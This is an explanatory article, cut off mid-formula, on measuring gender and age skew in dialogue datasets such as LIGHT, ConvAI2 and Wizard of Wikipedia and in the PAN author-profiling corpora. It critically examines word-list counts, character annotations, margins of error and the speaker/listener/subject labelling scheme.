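# Gender and age bias in dialogue datasets and author-profiling corpora

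## The corpora and what bias means in them

A dialogue dataset is a collection of conversations used to build and test programs that converse. An author-profiling corpus is a collection of texts, each labeled with facts about its writer, such as gender or age group. Researchers use it to build and test programs that guess those facts from the writing alone. Either kind of collection can include more men than women, or more people of some ages than of others. Such an imbalance is called *skew*, a neutral term that doesn't imply harm. Researchers worry that a program trained on a skewed collection may reproduce the skew in what it writes or in how it treats people.

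Facebook AI Research produced three of the best-known dialogue datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia, ConvAI2 and LIGHT, in 2018 and 2019, partly in collaboration with universities. The same laboratory then measured gender skew in them, and the researchers who did this were largely those who had made the datasets. Emily Dinan, for example, co-wrote both the papers that introduced the datasets and the papers that criticised them.

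These programs learn from a set of examples called the *training set*. Researchers hold back other examples, the *test set*, to see how well the program does on examples it was not trained on. Wizard of Wikipedia, for instance, has 166,787 utterances (an utterance is one speaker's turn) for training, 17,715 for adjusting the program during development and 17,497 for the final test.

A *classifier* is a program that takes in a text and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "male" or "25–34". Training uses texts that already have the correct labels, and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that its output matches those labels as often as possible. The classifier can therefore come to rely on any pattern that helps predict the labels, whether or not that pattern is a legitimate clue.

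A *generative dialogue model* writes the next reply in a conversation word by word. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the conversation so far and on patterns in the training set, and picks a likely one. An older kind, the retrieval model, chooses its reply from a stock of utterances that people have already written. It can favour some of those utterances over others, but only a generative model can write a sentence that nobody has written before. Wizard of Wikipedia and the dataset behind ConvAI2 both came with models of each kind, while today's chatbots are generative.

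### Who wrote the corpora, and for what

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) describes a corpus of 22,311 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. One worker played an "apprentice", curious and eager to chat, and the other a knowledgeable "wizard". Before each of the wizard's turns, software searched Wikipedia and showed the wizard some paragraphs that the apprentice could not see. The wizard clicked on the most useful sentence, or on an option for using none, and then wrote a reply, under instructions not to simply parrot the source. The conversations were intended to train a model that would take the wizard's place. Crowdworkers also supplied the 1,365 topics, which range from commuting and Gouda cheese to Arnold Schwarzenegger. Because only some of the topics are people, anyone studying how the corpus treats men and women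 as subjects has to pick out the conversations about people.

In ConvAI2, speakers talk about themselves in character. The dataset builds on PersonaChat, which Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* to help build chatbots with a consistent personality, something that models trained on thousands of different speakers tended to lack. Crowdworkers first wrote *personas*, character descriptions of five sentences with at most fifteen words each. They saw one example, a vegetarian who likes swimming and whose father used to work for Ford, and were told to leave out their own personal details. Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing a randomly chosen persona that the partner could not see. Their instructions were to chat naturally and get to know each other. People in an early trial talked about themselves too much, so the researchers added an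 instruction to ask questions as well as answer them.

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, by Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), describes how PersonaChat became the basis of a contest, with a prize at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. Since the original test set was already public, the organisers commissioned a hidden one with 100 new personas and 1,015 new conversations. They list 17,878 training conversations, exactly twice the 8,939 that PersonaChat sets aside for training, presumably because each conversation is counted twice, once from each speaker's side.

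*Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (Urbanek, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduces LIGHT, a dataset of role-played scenes set in a text-based game world. Crowdworkers first built the world. Given a category, such as "graveyard" or "bazaar", they described a place and its backstory and listed its characters and objects. In a later task, workers wrote a persona of three to five sentences for each of those characters. The resulting world has 663 places and 1,755 characters, including kings, servants, gravediggers, trolls and animals. Finally, pairs of workers played two characters in the same place. On each turn, a worker wrote a line and could add an action, such as handing over a sceptre, or a gesture, such as a wink. LIGHT has 10,777 of these scenes, collected to test whether a model predicts speech and behaviour better when it has a description of the surroundings.

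A preference for male characters could enter when someone puts a king in the castle rather than a queen, when someone, perhaps a different person, decides what the king is like, or when someone speaks his lines. Correcting it at one of these layers need not correct it at the others.

Funpedia consists of Wikipedia sentences reworded to sound more conversational, rather than actual dialogue. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) call it a less formal version of Wikipedia and credit it to the 2017 paper that introduced ParlAI, Facebook's software platform for dialogue research. They don't describe who reworded the sentences or what instructions those people received, which makes Funpedia the least documented of these corpora in the gender literature.

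Funpedia is grouped with the chat datasets because it contains sentences about people. Dinan and colleagues wanted to train classifiers that separately recognise the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person who speaks (labelled ABOUT, TO and AS). They looked for free, good-quality data in as many styles of writing as possible, from which they could recover at least one of the three. Conversations between personas provide information about speakers and listeners, and biographies show the gender of the person discussed. Dinan and colleagues kept only Funpedia's sentences about people, which gave them biography in a chatty register. They released it with gender labels alongside Wizard of Wikipedia, ConvAI2 and LIGHT.

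The PAN corpora, by contrast, come from contests in the computer analysis of texts, called "shared tasks". The organisers release labelled examples, competing teams build programs, and the organisers score those programs on texts whose labels the teams have not seen. PAN's *Author Profiling 2013* (2013), the task page for its first author-profiling contest, lists forensics, security and marketing as the uses. Police might want a linguistic profile of whoever wrote a harassing message, and a company might want to know what sort of people dislike its product. That year's texts were social-media posts in English and Spanish. *Overview of the author profiling task at PAN 2013* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2013) reports on 21 entries.

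The 2014 contest added blogs, tweets and hotel reviews, and sorted authors into five age groups from 18–24 to 65 and over (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2014, *Overview of the 2nd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2014*). The 2015 contest added Italian and Dutch, along with personality traits. In 2016 the organisers deliberately made the task harder. Teams trained their programs on tweets and were then tested on other kinds of writing, so that a program that had learned only patterns specific to Twitter would do badly (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016, *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*).

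Each author in the PAN corpora has one file, which holds, for example, up to 25 blog posts or up to 1,000 tweets. Almost none of this text is conversation in the ordinary sense, though the 2013 organisers included chat lines from sexual predators who posed as minors. The authors were writing for their own purposes, such as reviewing a hotel, and not performing a task for researchers.

PAN is a useful comparison for the dialogue sets largely because its labels describe the actual writer, although the organisers sometimes had to infer them from a profile. In ConvAI2 and LIGHT, gender belongs to a character, so a man can play the queen and the conversation may not reveal it. Dinan and colleagues (2020), who used personas to collect their own test data, warn that workers may perform a gender in an inauthentic or idiosyncratic way when it differs from theirs. PAN also has an age group for every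 English and Spanish author, whereas a ConvAI2 persona mentions age only if its writer happened to include it.

The two kinds of corpora are also linked intellectually. The idea that a text carries its speaker's gender comes from the study of authorship, which Dinan and colleagues trace to the nineteenth-century logician Augustus de Morgan, who suggested telling authors apart by their average word length. Reviews can serve the same purpose as PAN's texts, and the 2020 study used restaurant reviews as a source for the gender of authors. But a tweet to nobody in particular is a poor substitute for a reply to a known partner, and the organisers of the 2016 contest set it up because they doubted that findings from one kind of writing hold for another.

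### Three things that go by the name of bias

Writers on these corpora use "bias" to mean unequal numbers, different language about or by different groups, or harm to people. The three often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but one can occur without the others.

In LIGHT, for example, if the castles hold more kings than queens, adding queens will even out the numbers. But one queen in LIGHT says that she spends her days on embroidery and talk with the ladies, and one wife's persona is about cooking and cleaning for her husband. *Queens are Powerful too* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2019) gives these examples and argues that balancing the references to men and women is therefore not enough, since adding more queens like this one would leave the language unchanged. Sometimes the difference in language is subtler than a stereotype. According to the paper, a woman who wants to follow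 in her father's footsteps is not a problem in herself, but it becomes a problem if female characters are mainly defined by their relation to male ones. Finding that pattern requires a comparison across the corpus.

Harm is harder to define. Dinan and colleagues (2019) asked three annotators to read every LIGHT persona and flag any they considered offensive, leaving each to decide what counted. The researchers removed the personas that at least one annotator flagged, just over 2% of the total. But the annotators flagged none of the personas that the paper prints as examples of gender bias, including a woman with syphilis who sells sex in a tavern because she has no other way to support herself. The annotators may have been too lenient, or a persona may be unobjectionable on its own but part of an objectionable pattern, which reading personas one at a time would not reveal.

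PAN depends on differences in language between women and men and between the young and the old. One team in 2014, for example, had its program look for phrases such as "my husband" and "my wife". If these groups wrote in exactly the same way, no program could do better than guess. The differences alone don't wrong anyone. A police force or an advertiser that relies on them might wrong someone, depending on what it does with the program's guesses and how often they are mistaken.

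A statistical difference is not necessarily a wrong, and Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) base an objection to much of the literature on this point. For *Language (Technology) is Power*, they read 146 papers on bias in language systems, including 17 on language modelling or dialogue generation. They argue that calling a system biased implies that some of its behaviour is harmful, so anyone who does so should explain what the harm is, who suffers it and why it counts as harm. Many of the papers did not explain this. About a third (32%) had no apparent ethical motive and were often concerned only with system performance, and 16% gave a vague reason or none.

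Blodgett and colleagues divide the harms into two kinds. An *allocational* harm occurs when a system distributes something of value unfairly, such as credit or jobs. A *representational* harm occurs when a system demeans a group, shows it in a less favourable light than others or leaves it out. Thirty of the 146 papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. They usually measured a stereotype and then imagined its effect on the screening of job applications. This complaint is fair, and it applies with some force to chat datasets, because the portrayal of a character such as a fantasy queen does not determine who gets or loses a job.

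Skew still matters under the survey's argument. Blodgett and colleagues hold that representational harms are harmful in their own right, whatever happens later, and they include among these harms language that misrepresents the distribution of social groups in the population. They excluded studies that use language technology to measure prejudice in texts or in society, so their findings apply to a simple count of words in a dataset only by extension. Applied to such a count, their position requires an argument for why the skew is harmful. That argument is harder to make for LIGHT, because an invented kingdom has no real population to misrepresent. Dinan and colleagues (2019) argue that the makers of a fantasy world don't have to recreate the inequalities of the Middle Ages, so a shortage of women in it is a choice.

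In 2020 Dinan and colleagues quoted a textbook definition of bias, "demographic disparities in algorithmic systems that are objectionable for societal reasons", but used the word in a narrower sense. They reason that in an ideal world, texts about men, women and people of other genders would differ very little, apart from openly gendered words such as pronouns and names. A classifier that had to guess the gender from the rest of the text would then do no better than chance. They consider the texts biased to the extent that it does better.

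This definition lets researchers measure bias without first settling what is harmful. But it still depends on a value judgement, that in an ideal world texts about women and men ought to be nearly alike. Dinan and colleagues also bring harm into their paper, which opens with "socially undesirable patterns" and the risk of "poor user experiences". Blodgett and colleagues single out very similar wording, from a 2019 study of dialogue systems, as an example of a harm that nobody has explained. Dinan and colleagues call their usage the "traditional" one, which is also a little loose, because in statistics an estimate is biased if it misses the true value on average, and their definition contains no true value.

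The narrower definition also misses imbalance in how many texts are about each gender. A corpus could contain ten biographies of men for every biography of a woman, all in the same style and praising the same virtues. Apart from pronouns and names, a classifier could learn from it only that "male" is the safer guess, and Dinan and colleagues remove even that advantage by showing their classifier the smaller groups more often during training. By their definition, such a corpus would be free of bias, although it would be heavily skewed toward men.

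## Counting gendered words and gendered characters

Measuring how often a corpus mentions men and women is easier than measuring how it describes them. A researcher can count the words that mark people as male or female, or count the characters of each gender. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan and colleagues counted gendered words in six dialogue datasets and gendered characters in LIGHT and ConvAI2.

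### From replies to percentages

A word count starts from a fixed list of *gendered words*, such as "king", "she" or "daughter", that mark a person as male or female. A program compares every word of the text with the list and counts the male words, the female words and all words. The rate of gendered words is the number of gendered words divided by the number of all words. The male share of gendered words is the number of male words divided by the number of gendered words. Dinan and colleagues call this share "male bias", a slightly confusing name because a male bias of 50% means the text has equal numbers of male and female words.

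Suppose a dataset had only three replies: "The king lost his crown in the river", "My sister makes good bread" and "Do you think it will rain today?" Of their 20 words, "king" and "his" are male and "sister" is female. The rate of gendered words is 3 out of 20, or 15%, and the male share of gendered words is 2 out of 3, or 67%.

Yet these replies mention only one man and one woman. The king counts twice because the speaker also used "his". If the speaker had said "the crown" instead of "his crown", the male share would be 50%. A word count gives more weight to people whom speakers mention more often. A researcher may want this, since it roughly reflects how much of the conversation is about each person, but it doesn't show how many men and women are mentioned.

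### Six dialogue datasets

Dinan and colleagues counted gendered words in the training sets of LIGHT, Wizard of Wikipedia, ConvAI2, Daily Dialog (everyday conversations), Empathetic Dialogues (conversations about emotional experiences) and a dataset of Reddit comments. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the other two convert their percentages into words per 10,000.

| Dataset | Gendered words (% of all words) | Male share of gendered words (%) | Male words per 10,000 | Female words per 10,000 |
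|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | 0.94 | 73.4 | 69 | 25 |
| Reddit | 1.32 | 69.76 | 92 | 40 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.076 | 65.9 | 5 | 3 |
| Daily Dialog | 1.02 | 59.04 | 60 | 42 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.07 | 53.45 | 111 | 96 |
| ConvAI2 | 1.28 | 50.05 | 64 | 64 |

LIGHT has the largest male share, with nearly three male words for every female one, because its speakers rarely mention women. Male words are about as common in LIGHT (69 per 10,000) as in ConvAI2 (64), and much less common than in Empathetic Dialogues (111).

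The medieval setting probably explains some of this, but Reddit, which has no such setting, comes close at 70%. At the other end, ConvAI2 is almost exactly even, perhaps because strangers who are getting to know each other mention their mothers about as often as their fathers.

Wizard of Wikipedia has the lowest rate of gendered words, at 0.076%, or about one word in 1,300. That is less than a twelfth of the rate in LIGHT, the next lowest. Some of the gap makes sense, because people can discuss Gouda cheese without "he" or "she", and a list of common words would miss a name such as Arnold Schwarzenegger. A twelvefold gap is still surprising. A misplaced decimal point would explain it, although Dinan and colleagues printed the same figure in the 2019 and 2020 versions of the paper.

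If the figure is right, the 65.9% is less certain, because ten thousand words of Wizard would contain only about five male words and three female ones. A single extra "he" would move the male share from 63% to 67%. If gendered words were independent of one another, like coin tosses, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the male share and n is the number of gendered words. With 13 male words out of 20, p is 65% and the margin is 21 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 86%. With 1,300 out of 2,000, the share is the same but the margin is only two points.

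Dinan and colleagues give percentages without counts, so the margin of error for Wizard can only be estimated roughly. If its 166,787 training utterances average 15 words each, they contain about 2.5 million words, about 1,900 of them gendered, and the margin is again about two points.

But gendered words come in runs, because two people discussing Schwarzenegger will write "he" again and again. If a typical run had ten words of the same gender, the 1,900 words would be equivalent to only about 190 independent ones, and the margin of error would be nearly seven points. Wizard would still very likely be skewed toward men, but its place in the table between Reddit and Daily Dialog would be doubtful.

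Small counts also affect more recent work. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) matched a list of 18 words against samples of 1,000 English sentences. One sample of web text contained 16 male words and 15 female words, and another contained 15 and 14. They took the general agreement between their paired samples as a sign that the samples were representative. But with about 30 gendered words in each of these two samples, the margin of error for the male share is about 18 percentage points, so the close agreement was partly luck. They had chosen the sample size with a standard formula that called for at least 664 items, but they applied it to sentences, although the precision of the male share depends on the number of gendered words.

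### Counting characters

Counting characters instead of words avoids counting the same king twice. Dinan and colleagues asked annotators on the crowdwork marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the gender of each character in LIGHT and ConvAI2 from its persona. The annotators were supposed to choose "neutral" if the gender was not explicit. A phrase such as "I am a young woman" makes the gender explicit, but most personas contain no such phrase.

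The researchers also counted references to men and women in the text of the personas, using the same word list as before.

| Dataset | Male characters | Female characters | Neutral characters | Male references | Female references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | 258 | 159 | 1,460 | 1,238 | 439 |
| ConvAI2 | 1,048 | 1,109 | 4,214 | 1,148 | 1,283 |

Among the characters with a gender, 62% are male in LIGHT and 49% in ConvAI2. (The LIGHT characters add up to 1,877, more than the 1,755 its makers had reported, and Dinan and colleagues don't explain the difference.) The male share of references is 47% in ConvAI2 and 74% in LIGHT, where it is almost the same as the male share of gendered words in the conversations.

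Gendered references in LIGHT skew more heavily male than its characters do, partly because descriptions of female characters tend to mention men. For example, the persona of a king's chief wife counts as one female character, but her description contains eight male words, including three mentions of the king, one each of her father, sons and husband, and the words "he" and "his". It contains only two female words, "wife" and "women", or three if the word list includes "concubines".

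The character counts depend on the annotators' judgement. Most characters are neutral, 78% in LIGHT and 66% in ConvAI2. Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may have assumed a gender for some characters without one, such as a doctor, and that this could have exaggerated the gap.

Such mistakes would explain the whole gap in LIGHT only if annotators had wrongly labelled 99 genderless characters as male and none as female, which would make nearly two in five of the male labels wrong. The paper gives no figure for how often annotators agreed, which would have helped to rule this out. Mistakes could more easily change the near-equality in ConvAI2, because the difference is only 61 characters and more than 4,000 are neutral.

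The LIGHT characters farmer Bob and farmer Bob's wife show that male and female characters can be equal in number but described unequally. Bob was born in a poor village, eats what he and his family grow, and loves being close to the earth. His wife has no name, and readers learn only that she is married to Bob, likes looking after the animals and helps him every day on the farm.

A count of characters would record this pair as balanced, but a count of gendered words would give a male share of 0%, because "wife" is the only gendered word in either description. LIGHT also has stereotyped men, such as a father who provides meat and keeps a roof over his children's heads, and a husband who tries to be strong.

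### Asking for better characters

Dinan and colleagues wanted to add interesting and independent women to LIGHT, so they asked crowdworkers to write new characters. They showed the workers examples with gender-neutral names but female personas, such as an adventurer who is passionate about exploring the world. Their instructions asked for "strong and diverse descriptions" and told workers to avoid anything hateful, offensive or stereotypical. The workers still wrote three times as many male characters as female ones, a larger imbalance than in the original dataset, where the ratio is 1.6 to 1.

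Dinan and colleagues attribute this result to the "inherent gender biases" of the available crowdworkers. They may be right, but they had no comparison group of workers who received different instructions or wrote for a different setting. The medieval setting may have led workers to write fewer women than they would have for a modern office. The instructions also asked for diversity in general, not equal numbers of men and women, so a worker could follow them by making a character unusual in some other way, such as a blacksmith who is afraid of fire. The result seems to show only that a general request for diverse characters, even with women as examples, did not produce as many women as men.

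The researchers report that they left all the new male characters out of the dataset because they would have made the imbalance worse, but their table lists 120 new male characters and 151 new female ones. Either they did not remove them all, or the 120 came from another step that the paper doesn't describe. These additions, together with copies of old personas in which annotators had swapped the gender, brought LIGHT's totals to 608 male and 646 female characters. References to men still outnumbered references to women, by 2,543 to 2,215.

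### What a word list misses

The word list behind these counts comes from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). Word embeddings represent each word as a series of numbers, with similar numbers for words that people use in similar ways. Ordinary embeddings link "doctor" with men and "nurse" with women. Zhao and colleagues wanted to confine information about gender to a single number in each series, so that other researchers could easily remove it.

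To do this, they sorted words into male, female and neutral by their definitions in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. This suited their purpose because "waitress" is female by definition and "doctor" is not. But a definition doesn't show whom a speaker is referring to in a particular conversation.

Dinan and colleagues point out that the list also lacks "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT. In the example with three replies, replacing "my sister" with "the wench" would raise the male share from 67% to 100%, because the list would find no female words. Pronouns make up for some of these gaps. When one LIGHT character admires a "sultry wench with fire in her eyes", the list would still pick up "her". Even so, LIGHT's figure of 73.4% may be somewhat too high, unless the list also lacks as many common words for men. The missing words are insulting or dated, and someone looking for sexist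 language would especially want to find them.

The list may also include words it shouldn't. Dinan and colleagues later released 222 pairs of gendered words, and the pairs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, include god and goddess, guys and gals, host and hostess, and bull and cow. The 2019 table may not be based on exactly these words. If it is, "oh my god" adds a male word to the count, and so does "hey guys", even when said to a group of women. Any mention of a cow adds a female word. Some pairs don't describe people or animals, such as monastery and convent, barbershop and hair salon, or the drugs Cialis and Viagra, with Viagra listed as the female word.

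These errors probably don't cancel out. People often use "guys", "host" and "actor" for anyone, but they rarely use "gals", "hostess" and "actress" for men. These false matches would tend to raise the male share, as the missing words do.

Even the length of the list is unclear. Eaton and Naghavi (2022), in *[Re] Reproduction and Extension of "Queens are Powerful too"*, repeated the experiments on LIGHT and found 1,049 words in the full list from Zhao and colleagues, and 421 in a shorter list that Dinan and colleagues had made for swapping genders. The chatbot that Eaton and Naghavi trained on the unmodified dataset used a smaller share of male words than the original one had. They suggest that Dinan and colleagues may have used the shorter list for part of their analysis, but add that this would contradict the original paper.

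Researchers also disagree about which words belong on such a list. Bartl and Leavy (2022), in *Towards Lexical Gender Inference*, found that earlier studies had used from two to about 120 gendered expressions. The 18-word list that Derner and colleagues used includes pronouns and words such as "man" and "girl", but not "king" or "sister". In the three example replies, it would match only "his" and give a male share of 100%.

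A list can also contain mistakes. *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) has a separate list for each collection of text it examines, and one of them puts "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones. Another puts "Husband" under male and "husband" under female, which looks like a slip, though the first list may reflect the reasoning that a man is more likely to have a wife.

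A deeper problem is that word counts miss bias that depends on context. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan and colleagues print a conversation between a merchant and a wife as an example of biased dialogue. She talks about little except her cleaning, and he implies that it is her job, but neither uses a gendered word. The conversation therefore does not affect LIGHT's 73.4%, and a dataset full of such conversations would have no gendered words to count.

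"He" and "his" can also refer to a person whose gender the speaker doesn't know, as in "a good doctor listens to his patients". *Gender Bias in Text* (Doughman and Khreich, 2022) treats this generic "he" as a separate type of bias. A program that matches single words can't distinguish it from a "he" that refers to a particular man. This is an error when counting how many men a corpus mentions, but not when measuring how often its writers treat men as the default, because the generic "he" is an instance of that.

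The lists cover only two genders. Calling a non-binary person "they" adds nothing to either total, and the male share leaves out any third group. Zhao and colleagues left other genders to future work. Dinan and colleagues wrote that later research should represent gender in a "more continuous" way. The neutral label in the character counts doesn't solve this problem, because it covers any character whose persona doesn't specify a gender.

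### Dictionaries, language models and recorded gender

One way to fill the gaps is to look words up automatically. Bartl and Leavy wrote a program that searches a word's dictionary definitions for plainly gendered terms such as "woman", "male" or "daughter". It labels "nun" as female, for instance, because a nun is defined as "a woman belonging to a religious order". The program uses three dictionaries, searches at most the first 20 words of the first four definitions in each, and takes a majority vote.

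The program was right about 84% of the nouns in a sample from Wikipedia and 87% of a list of words with known genders. It would probably catch "hag", which dictionaries define as an old woman. It would also pick up changes in usage once dictionaries record them, which can be slow. WordNet still defined "businessman" as a person in business, so Bartl and Leavy added a rule that words ending in "-man" are male, with exceptions such as "human". They left "actor" out of their test list because people now use it for women too.

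A dictionary can't show whether "host" refers to a man in a particular sentence. Derner and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to classify words in context. For each sentence, the model listed the nouns and pronouns, decided whether each one referred to a person, and gave its grammatical gender. They designed the method for Spanish, in which even nouns for objects have a gender. The word for "table" is feminine, for example, so a simple count of feminine words wouldn't measure how often a text mentions women. On 100 sentences that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model found and correctly classified 89% of the nouns and pronouns.

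In Spanish samples from parliamentary debates, news and the web, the method found between four and six masculine references to people for every feminine one. For English versions of the same texts, the 18-word list had given masculine-to-feminine ratios between 1.1 and 3.4. Derner and colleagues warn against comparing the results directly, since the methods differ. Spanish speakers also traditionally use masculine plurals for mixed groups, so a plural noun for male and female doctors counts as masculine. The researchers defend counting these plurals as masculine because naming both genders is now the preferred form.

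In English dialogue, checking whether each word refers to a person would remove cows and many instances of "oh my god" from the count. The model would still have to recognise a generic "he", and Derner and colleagues' version has only two genders. Cost is not a serious obstacle to a recount. Derner and colleagues spent about $70 on 8,000 Spanish sentences. At that price, LIGHT's roughly 111,000 utterances would cost about $1,000 if each were one sentence long.

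Makers of some newer datasets have avoided much of the counting by recording gender from the start. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a bank of 743,010 invented users, of whom 48.9% are female, 49.1% male and 2.0% non-binary. The female and male shares are nearly equal by design, so they don't show what balance the writers or models behind the descriptions would have produced otherwise. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) examines a million invented Korean residents released by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Every record includes a sex, an age and seven written descriptions, but the sex labels don't show whether the women are described in the same way as farmer Bob's wife.

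Other new datasets still depend on guesses about gender. *PicPersona-TOD* (2025), a set of conversations in which a program adapts its style to a picture of the user, uses a model to infer each user's gender from the picture. The model labelled 47.7% of users as male and 35.8% as female, leaving about one in six with neither label. Of the users it labelled, 57% were labelled male, but a model can assume a gender from a picture just as an annotator can from the word "doctor".

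Researchers also have no agreed threshold at which a male share becomes a problem. In *ComPASS* (2026), 57% of the invented users for conversations about emotional support are male, and the paper calls this split "relatively balanced". Dinan and colleagues called LIGHT "highly gender imbalanced" when 62% of its gendered characters were male.

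## Separating the gender of the speaker, the listener and the person discussed

A word list can identify "sister" in a sentence, but not whether the sister is speaking, listening or absent. In 2020 Dinan and colleagues proposed labeling each text separately for the gender of the person discussed (ABOUT), the person addressed (TO) and the speaker or writer (AS).

The sentence "Hey, John, I'm Jane, and this is my brother" extends an example in the paper. Its ABOUT label is male because it discusses the brother, its TO label is male because John is the listener, and its AS label is female because Jane is the speaker. A count of gendered words would find only "brother" and give a male share of 100%, although the speaker is a woman.

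A label can also be neutral or unknown. Neutral is for characters who are non-binary or have no gender by definition, such as a magic tree. Unknown is for someone who may well have a gender that the text doesn't reveal, such as a stranger who says only "Hello!"

The genders of the speaker, the listener and the person discussed can each affect the wording. A man might discuss hairstyles differently with another man than with a woman. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) explains that mixing up these roles also causes translation errors. Many languages have different words for a male and a female teacher, so a program that translates "I am a teacher" needs the speaker's gender, which isn't in the English sentence but may be evident from the speaker's voice. For "She is a doctor", the program needs the gender of the person discussed, which the pronoun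 indicates.

Some researchers still count gendered words without separating the roles. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports such a count for chatbots' answers but warns that "he" may refer to a client or a patient. The count therefore can't show how a chatbot describes its own gender.

### How each dataset got its labels

Dinan and colleagues labelled eight existing datasets. Most of the labels are *imputed*, meaning that a rule or program supplied them rather than the person concerned or a human annotator.

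For Wikipedia, a program picked out pages whose titles looked like people's names. It counted "he", "she" and "they" on each page, chose a gender for the page from the counts, and gave that label to every paragraph. This takes little work and is probably right for most biographies, since they refer to their subject more than to anyone else. But a paragraph about the husband on an actress's page is still labeled as text about a woman.

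The researchers labelled Funpedia in a similar way. Its sentence about the screenwriter Max Landis has a male label but no pronoun, so the label must come from outside the sentence. Each sentence in the released data also has a style, such as "Humorous", that its writer had to adopt, which is one of the few clues to how Funpedia's writers worked.

The researchers kept only the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations about biographies and labelled them by the same method. The Wizard sample on the public Hugging Face download page for the labels, *md gender bias*, is an opening line about Krav Maga, a form of self-defence, wrongly labelled "male". The program may have treated Krav Maga as a person's name and then counted the pronouns for the man who devised it. Since this is the only example shown, the data probably contains other errors.

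For ConvAI2 and LIGHT, human annotators labeled each character's gender based on its persona. Each utterance then took its AS label from its speaker and its TO label from the other character. Because the two characters take turns, the AS and TO counts are nearly the same. LIGHT has many animals and other creatures, but none of its utterances is labeled neutral. Characters such as talking trees seem to have been labeled "unknown", along with people whose personas don't mention a gender.

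The labels in the other three datasets depend on longer chains of guesses. Image Chat consists of conversations about pictures, and its ABOUT labels come from captions written by a program. If the caption mentions a young girl with a pink umbrella, the label is female. For Yelp reviews, an older classifier guessed each reviewer's gender, and the researchers kept only the guesses made with very high confidence. A classifier trained on these reviews learns to imitate the older one, and its training data include few women whose writing the older one classified as male.

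Researchers who used OpenSubtitles, which contains film dialogue, inferred each character's gender from words such as "daughter" and from statistics on American baby names. They assumed that the next character to speak was the one addressed, which is wrong whenever someone other than the person addressed speaks next.

Names are also an imperfect guide to gender. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024) notes that parents give some names to both boys and girls, and that a name's usual gender can change over time. In *Gender Representation and Bias in Indian Civil Service Mock Interviews*, Banerjee, Dutta and colleagues (2024) asked a social scientist to infer the gender of interview candidates from names alone, and compared the answers with labels based on videos, news articles and résumés. Agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equivalent check is impossible for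 OpenSubtitles because Dinan and colleagues have not released its AS and TO labels, which their project page still lists as "coming soon".

### The counts and the male shares

The counts below are those of Dinan and colleagues. The male share leaves out the neutral and unknown items.

| Dataset | Item counted | Label | Male | Female | Neutral | Unknown | Male share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
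| Wikipedia | paragraphs | ABOUT | 10M | 1M | 1M | – | 91 |
| Funpedia | sentences | ABOUT | 19K | 3K | 1K | – | 86 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | utterances | ABOUT | 6K | 1K | 1K | – | 86 |
| Image Chat | utterances | ABOUT | 39K | 15K | 154K | – | 72 |
| Yelp | reviews | AS | 1M | 1M | – | – | 50 |
| ConvAI2 | utterances | AS | 22K | 22K | – | 86K | 50 |
| ConvAI2 | utterances | TO | 22K | 22K | – | 86K | 50 |
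| OpenSubtitles | utterances | AS | 149K | 69K | – | 131K | 68 |
| OpenSubtitles | utterances | TO | 95K | 45K | – | 209K | 68 |
| LIGHT | utterances | AS | 13K | 8K | – | 83K | 62 |
| LIGHT | utterances | TO | 13K | 8K | – | 83K | 62 |

ConvAI2 is as even here as in the counts of words and characters. LIGHT's 62% matches the male share of its gendered characters, so male and female characters seem to get about the same number of lines each.

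The 86% for Wizard is probably too high, because the researchers seem to have rounded every count down to the thousand. Wizard's three counts add up to 8,000, but the training file that Dinan and colleagues released has 10,449 utterances. Rounding to the nearest thousand could explain a gap of at most 1,500, while rounding down could explain almost 3,000. LIGHT and OpenSubtitles have the same problem. LIGHT's counts add up to 104,000, but its released file has 106,122 utterances.

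If the researchers rounded down and counted the released file, Wizard has at least 6,451 male utterances and 1,451 female ones. Its male share would then be between 76% and 83%. By the same reasoning, Funpedia's would be between 83% and 87%, so both remain heavily skewed toward men.

Even the corrected share for Wizard is well above the 65.9% that Dinan and colleagues found in 2019 when they counted its gendered words. The two figures don't conflict, because the word count covers the whole training set of 166,787 utterances, while the labels cover only the conversations about biographies, about 6% of the set. The other conversations are about topics such as commuting and cheese, where people may mention a mother as readily as a father.

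The word count and the utterance labels also count different things. In a conversation about Arnold Schwarzenegger, "When did that film come out?" is labelled as an utterance about a man, but it has no gendered words to add to the word count. A question about his wife adds a female word, but the utterance is still labelled male. If half of Wizard's gendered words came from the biographical conversations and were 80% male, and the other half were 52% male, the male share for the whole set would be 66%.

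### A classifier for three labels

Dinan and colleagues wanted to label new text automatically, so they trained a classifier on all eight datasets. They based it on BERT, a language model from 2018 that turns a text into a list of numbers. The classifier turns the text into one such list and each possible label, such as "TO:masculine", into another. It then multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which is called a dot product:

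score(text, label) = t₁l₁ + t₂l₂ + … + tₙlₙ

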